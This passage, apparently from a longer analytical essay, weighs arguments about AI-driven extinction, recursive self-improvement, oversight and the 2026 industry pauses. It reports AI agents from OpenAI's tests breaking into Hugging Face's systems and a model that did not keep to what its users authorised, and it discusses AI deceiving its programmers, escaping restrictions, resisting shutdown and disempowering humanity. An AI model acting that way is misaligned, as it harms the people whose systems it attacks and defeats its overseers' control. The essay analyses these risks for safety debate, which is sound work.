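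But Rotterdam is a favourable example for this argument, because the Dutch gave in to an army that had already invaded and was winning. German bombing killed tens of thousands of people in Britain over the following year, but the British did not surrender, partly because there was no German army in the country. An AI would have no soldiers, so it would have to find people willing to act for it or gain control of enough machines. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money. It admits that all this is speculative.

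AI systems in 2026 do not seem able to take that first step. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some ability to gain access, but they controlled only part of one company's computers, which is very far from controlling a country.

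In the Observatory's account, the AI disempowers people first, and extinction then depends on whether it goes on to kill them. If it tried, people could no longer count on most of the protections RAND identified, because no independent government would be left to notice a plot and the AI could eventually reach every remote community.

An AI might cause extinction without aiming at it, although RAND's first requirement assumes that it would have to. People have wiped out many species by taking their habitat or hunting too many of them, usually without wanting to eliminate them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease, by contrast, contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. They also mention that a highly capable AI might alter the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether people survived. It might, for example, cover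 farmland with solar panels or let the atmosphere change in ways that did not affect machines.

This is a serious gap in RAND's argument, but it applies to a later stage than the ones the team examined. While people run the world, they would notice someone covering their farmland and try to stop it. An AI that hadn't already defeated them would therefore need to plan an attack, so RAND's first requirement is reasonable at that stage, though much less reasonable once nobody can object.

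### Weapons nobody has thought of

The Observatory also complains that RAND did not explain why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, expecting a superintelligence to win with some technology that people have not developed and might not recognise as a weapon. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined microscopic machines that kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a far more capable mind than his would presumably find a better method.

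They compare the situation to a game against a top chess program. You can be very confident that the program will beat you without being able to predict any of its moves. If you could predict them all, you would be as good at chess as it is. On this view, no human could say exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Past surprises give this argument some support. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. A careful study of extinction threats in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on a type of synthetic microbe that nobody has yet made, because they thought it could pose a risk of unprecedented scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say that technologies nobody has developed yet are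 plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction, and their reasoning does not depend on superintelligence.

The claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares make it, is almost impossible to test. If experts can't find a method that would work, that doesn't count against the claim, because the method is supposed to be beyond them. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would travel faster than light, by some means we aren't clever enough to see. Most people would reject that argument because they think physics rules out faster-than-light travel, however intelligent the traveller, so intelligence alone can't establish that a method exists.

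The chess comparison has the same weakness. A chess program beats people from the normal starting position, where both sides have the same pieces. If it starts without its queen and both rooks, a strong human player will usually win. In noughts and crosses, the best player in the world can't beat a careful child, because there is no winning strategy. A superintelligence would start with little or no control over the physical world, and we don't know whether there is an easy way to kill everyone from that position.

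Researchers can test some parts of the claim before anyone builds a superintelligence, including how much an AI can work out by thinking rather than through slow experiments, and how quickly it can turn a design into a physical object with ordinary equipment. In the case of the atomic bomb, physicists could see by 1939 that one might be possible, but the United States needed six more years and a workforce of over a hundred thousand to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case if AI systems began to design complicated machines that worked the first time, with hardly any experiments and no special factories. Their case would be weaker if every major invention still took years of trial and error and a large industrial effort, because an AI would have to do much of the work where people could see it.

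RAND's hypothesis is easier to test, but examples can't prove it. One convincing scenario would refute it, while three unconvincing ones don't rule out others, including those nobody has imagined. The study therefore gives good reasons to think that extinction would be hard to cause with the best-known weapons, but much weaker reasons to think that it would be hard for a superintelligence to cause. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to resist the second conclusion. But the history of unexpected inventions shows only that a weapon of the required kind might exist. To be nearly certain that a superintelligence could cause extinction without difficulty, they would need evidence that such a weapon is physically possible and that an AI could make it without a large industry.

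## Would there be time to notice and stop it?

There would probably be warnings. Several came in 2026, and AI companies responded by pausing some of their training for weeks at a time, though no law required it. Whether later warnings would leave enough time depends largely on how much AI systems speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this process is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself, but replacing one of the estimate's inputs with another published figure would reverse the result.

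### Four ways to survive

Most writing on AI risk describes how things could go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They find four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it that powerful.
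3. Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: some powerful systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of each one failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. "Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems govern but let people run their own lives, although that would still be disempowerment.

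They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident about survival. That depends on how small a risk counts as negligible. For the total risk to fall below 1 per cent, each of the four needs about a 68 per cent chance, which is optimistic but hardly absurd. For it to fall below 0.1 per cent, each needs 82 per cent.

The alignment story depends on how training affects an AI system's goals. The other three depend on time: how long AI takes to become dangerous, whether governments act before then, and whether overseers can keep up.

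### One attempt or a long rehearsal?

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix it. Yudkowsky thinks this method stops working once a failure would kill everyone. In the version of his essay on MIRI's website, he says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Developers might not realise they had reached that point. One of his examples is the point at which a system could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

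He agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones, because he thinks some problems appear only once a system is clever enough. He has no evidence to go on, but guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after it became able to deceive its programmers deliberately. Researchers could try to produce these later problems in a laboratory beforehand, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still worked in a much stronger system.

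In his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical try. But he argued that researchers could gain useful experience before then by studying small alignment failures, comparing methods and improving them by trial and error, as in other sciences. He was more worried that nothing would force companies to finish that work before they built something dangerous.

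His reply was less reassuring than its reputation suggests. He also thought that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful existential risk every year, and thought the world might respond unproductively even then.

Paul Christiano's hope that people would have time to practise fits his expectation of gradual progress. He had predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader objected to the suggestion that "basically just Paul" held such views, saying that he and several others had agreed with the predictions at the time. But a commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argued that progress could be gradual until AI can do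 research without people, and then jump. Developers would have to stop at just the right point if they wanted to use such a system to build defences before anyone had a superintelligence.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face support Christiano's claim about practice, because they misbehaved while still far too weak to threaten humanity, and researchers could study how. But earlier signs had appeared during training, and people did not take them seriously enough. That failure is closer to Christiano's worry than to Yudkowsky's.

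Christiano warned in September 2026 that people might soon lose control of AI. He had changed his mind about timing more than he had come to accept Yudkowsky's argument. His new safety role at OpenAI would make little sense if he now thought that nobody could learn anything useful from existing systems.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which better algorithms let developers get a more capable AI system out of the same chips, and that system then helps them find still better algorithms. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

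The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, arguing that people who expect an explosion assume rapid growth without good evidence. Ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step can hold up a whole process, however much the other steps speed up. And computer programs have often needed enormous increases in computing power for modest gains in performance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists Thorstad's paper among what might be the strongest pieces on the sceptical side.

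Cunningham and colleagues express the disagreement as a question about growth rates. Suppose that researchers double the efficiency of AI algorithms. If new improvements then arrive twice as fast, percentage growth stays steady, because the efficiency they add to has also doubled. If they arrive 2.3 times as fast, percentage growth rises with every doubling. If they arrive only 1.4 times as fast, percentage growth slows and the loop fades.

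In their basic model, the loop accelerates without any increase in staff or computing power if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. *b* is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, and *c* is the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

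Thorstad's point about ideas concerns *a*. Economists have found that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. But a better tractor does not help much in designing the next one. AI might be different because of *b* × *c*, and the history of other industries provides little evidence about the size of that term. Good wrongly assumed that full automation guaranteed an explosion. Even if AI did all the research, progress could keep slowing if ideas became harder to find more quickly than AI became better at finding them.

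### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

AI is doing more of the work of developing AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need an outside check.

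Even an accurate share would not be enough to work out how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent is a share of total working time, and AI reduces that part to nothing while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.35 times as fast. This is the simplest form of Thorstad's bottleneck argument, which weakens as the share approaches 100 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and puts Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 one point apart. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have recently both grown about threefold a year, so doubling efficiency has taken roughly a doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough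 to double research effort again, which is about 15 per cent more research for each point.

Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Claude models gained 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

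The true figure may well be below 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and an engineer's time is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

However, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimates that they become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If everything else stays the same, his figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' estimate exceeds it. A lower estimate of 2.5 times a year raises the threshold to 18 per cent.

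An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the latest gains would be about 19 per cent a point. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their other evidence also suggests that the effect is growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

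So Thorstad is right that an explosion does not follow automatically, and the best guess is that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. But AI can still improve very quickly while companies keep adding chips and staff, and their growing revenue pays for more of both. This economic loop is slower than the one inside research, because chips and data centres take time to build, but it could make up for a shortfall in the research loop.

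### Why an acceleration might fade

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 million dollars, and that AI can improve only one of them. The first tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 million to 55 million, but the second cuts it only to 50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown, a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

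Computing power may be the most important limit. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and other work, and the rest on the final training of models it released. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Many of the algorithms that have driven recent progress help most in very large training runs, so a better algorithm may be of little use until a company has enough chips to use it at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues have not settled how strict these limits are. The best study of whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

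They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier areas. That might delay an AI system's ability to run an economy, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a computer can also easily check whether a break-in worked. A system could become superhuman at escaping from restrictions while still mediocre at managing a factory.

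A temporary spurt in AI progress could also cause the danger Yudkowsky describes, since AI only has to improve until people can no longer control it. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark is far more confident of rapid change. In May 2026 he put a 60 per cent chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He also believes the singularity has begun, but defines it as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Someone could accept that without expecting an intelligence explosion, and still worry that overseers would miss something important.

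### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have decades to adapt, however fast the research goes, because AI helps or harms people mainly when somebody uses it. Organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The two examined about 50 systems for predicting what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each step had to be safe on real roads.

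Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without making its goals perfect. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use and limit what it has access to. They compare this to the defence against fraudulent emails, where companies filter emails, protect web browsers and train their staff rather than try to build a word processor that cannot write such an email.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* reply point by point. They expect recursive self-improvement to produce a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years of their reply, which they seem to have written in mid-2025. They say the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be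 slow to buy a sepsis tool. The adopters who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies start using their own models at once.

They also deny that two decades of work on self-driving cars reveals a natural speed limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But it does show that a mind can learn to drive without millions of dangerous miles. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become about as good at learning from little data, though this is a forecast and not an established trend.

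They agree that control methods such as audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is near the human level, because these methods buy time for something better. They doubt that the same methods would contain a superintelligence, and they think developers will eventually need systems that do not want to escape. An intelligence agency similarly locks its filing cabinets but also tries hard to make sure that its staff are not working for the enemy.

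They also criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for treating catastrophic misalignment as too speculative to guide policy. They point out that in early March 2020, predictions of a global Covid disaster still rested on unproven assumptions, including that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. Waiting for proof was a mistake. This is one chosen example, as they acknowledge, and plenty of other scares have come to nothing. But it shows that uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it.

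The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But slow adoption gives much less protection against an agent that escapes from its developer. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, so it would have happened even if every hospital and bank had refused to adopt AI.

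The same attack gives mixed evidence about whether people can control AI agents. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the behaviour in later tests. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier. The week's delay did not matter much in this case, but it might matter a great deal with a system that could copy itself elsewhere or help to build a stronger one.

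Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could last even if it worked at first, because every method depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch. If overseers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of a disastrous failure within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. Safety methods may also fall behind whenever AI gains a new ability, and developers tend to use any margin of safety to build something more powerful. These are good reasons not to rely on oversight for ever, but much weaker reasons to expect it to fail in the next ten or twenty years, and people could use that time to improve alignment.

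### Did anyone heed the warnings of 2026?

Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would be hard to get. They quote Amodei, who told an interviewer that AI was not yet an emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". They think an accident could change people's minds, and they mention the airship industry, which did not survive the Hindenburg disaster. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. A small accident is likely but unlikely to lead to a ban, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone is much less likely.

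They add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that developers must not be able to blame it on an easily fixed fault. The attack on Hugging Face meets the first condition but not the second, since OpenAI could blame the unusual circumstances of the test.

OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their work in response. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

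OpenAI then began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first model the company had placed at its critical level of cyber risk, and most users did not get its full hacking abilities. Later that month, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that work would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

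These decisions count against the view that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and they decide for themselves when it is safe to resume. They can also change their own rules. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, so that it would stop only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

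Amodei proposed something firmer in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step alone, but the other two require agreement from other companies and governments.

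On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The title of the Associated Press's report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), is fair, because the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might well notice a danger sooner, but a company could ignore the auditor without breaking any law.

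All this is far from a cultural plateau, which would require a ban lasting thousands of years. A shorter delay could still help if researchers used it well. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that if better safeguards prevent every moderate accident, people may see no reason to stop before AI becomes too powerful for those safeguards. They accept that this rarely justifies letting an accident happen. It is more practical to investigate near misses thoroughly and publish the results, so that people can learn without a disaster.

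### Rivals who fear coming second

A company or country that stops work on AGI gives up the rewards of being first, while its rivals can still endanger everyone. The US government has mostly encouraged this rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Only two weeks before the White House accord, he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for policies to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

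Rendall and colleagues argue that a race with China is dangerous for the United States itself. The United States might lose, or the fear of losing might start a war, since a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. The winner might also build a superintelligence that nobody could control, which would make winning worthless. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could improve safety by itself without giving up as much as talk of a race suggests, and it should avoid provoking China into a race.

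Their argument will not persuade a government that expects to keep control of the AI it builds. Officials who put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent may prefer that risk to living under a rival's superintelligence, but if they put it at 50 per cent, they should not want anyone to win the race, including themselves. Warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face could therefore weaken the race even without a treaty, by raising each government's estimate of the chance that it will lose control of its own systems.

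The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, neither of which commits the two countries to slow down. The next exchange is due by November.
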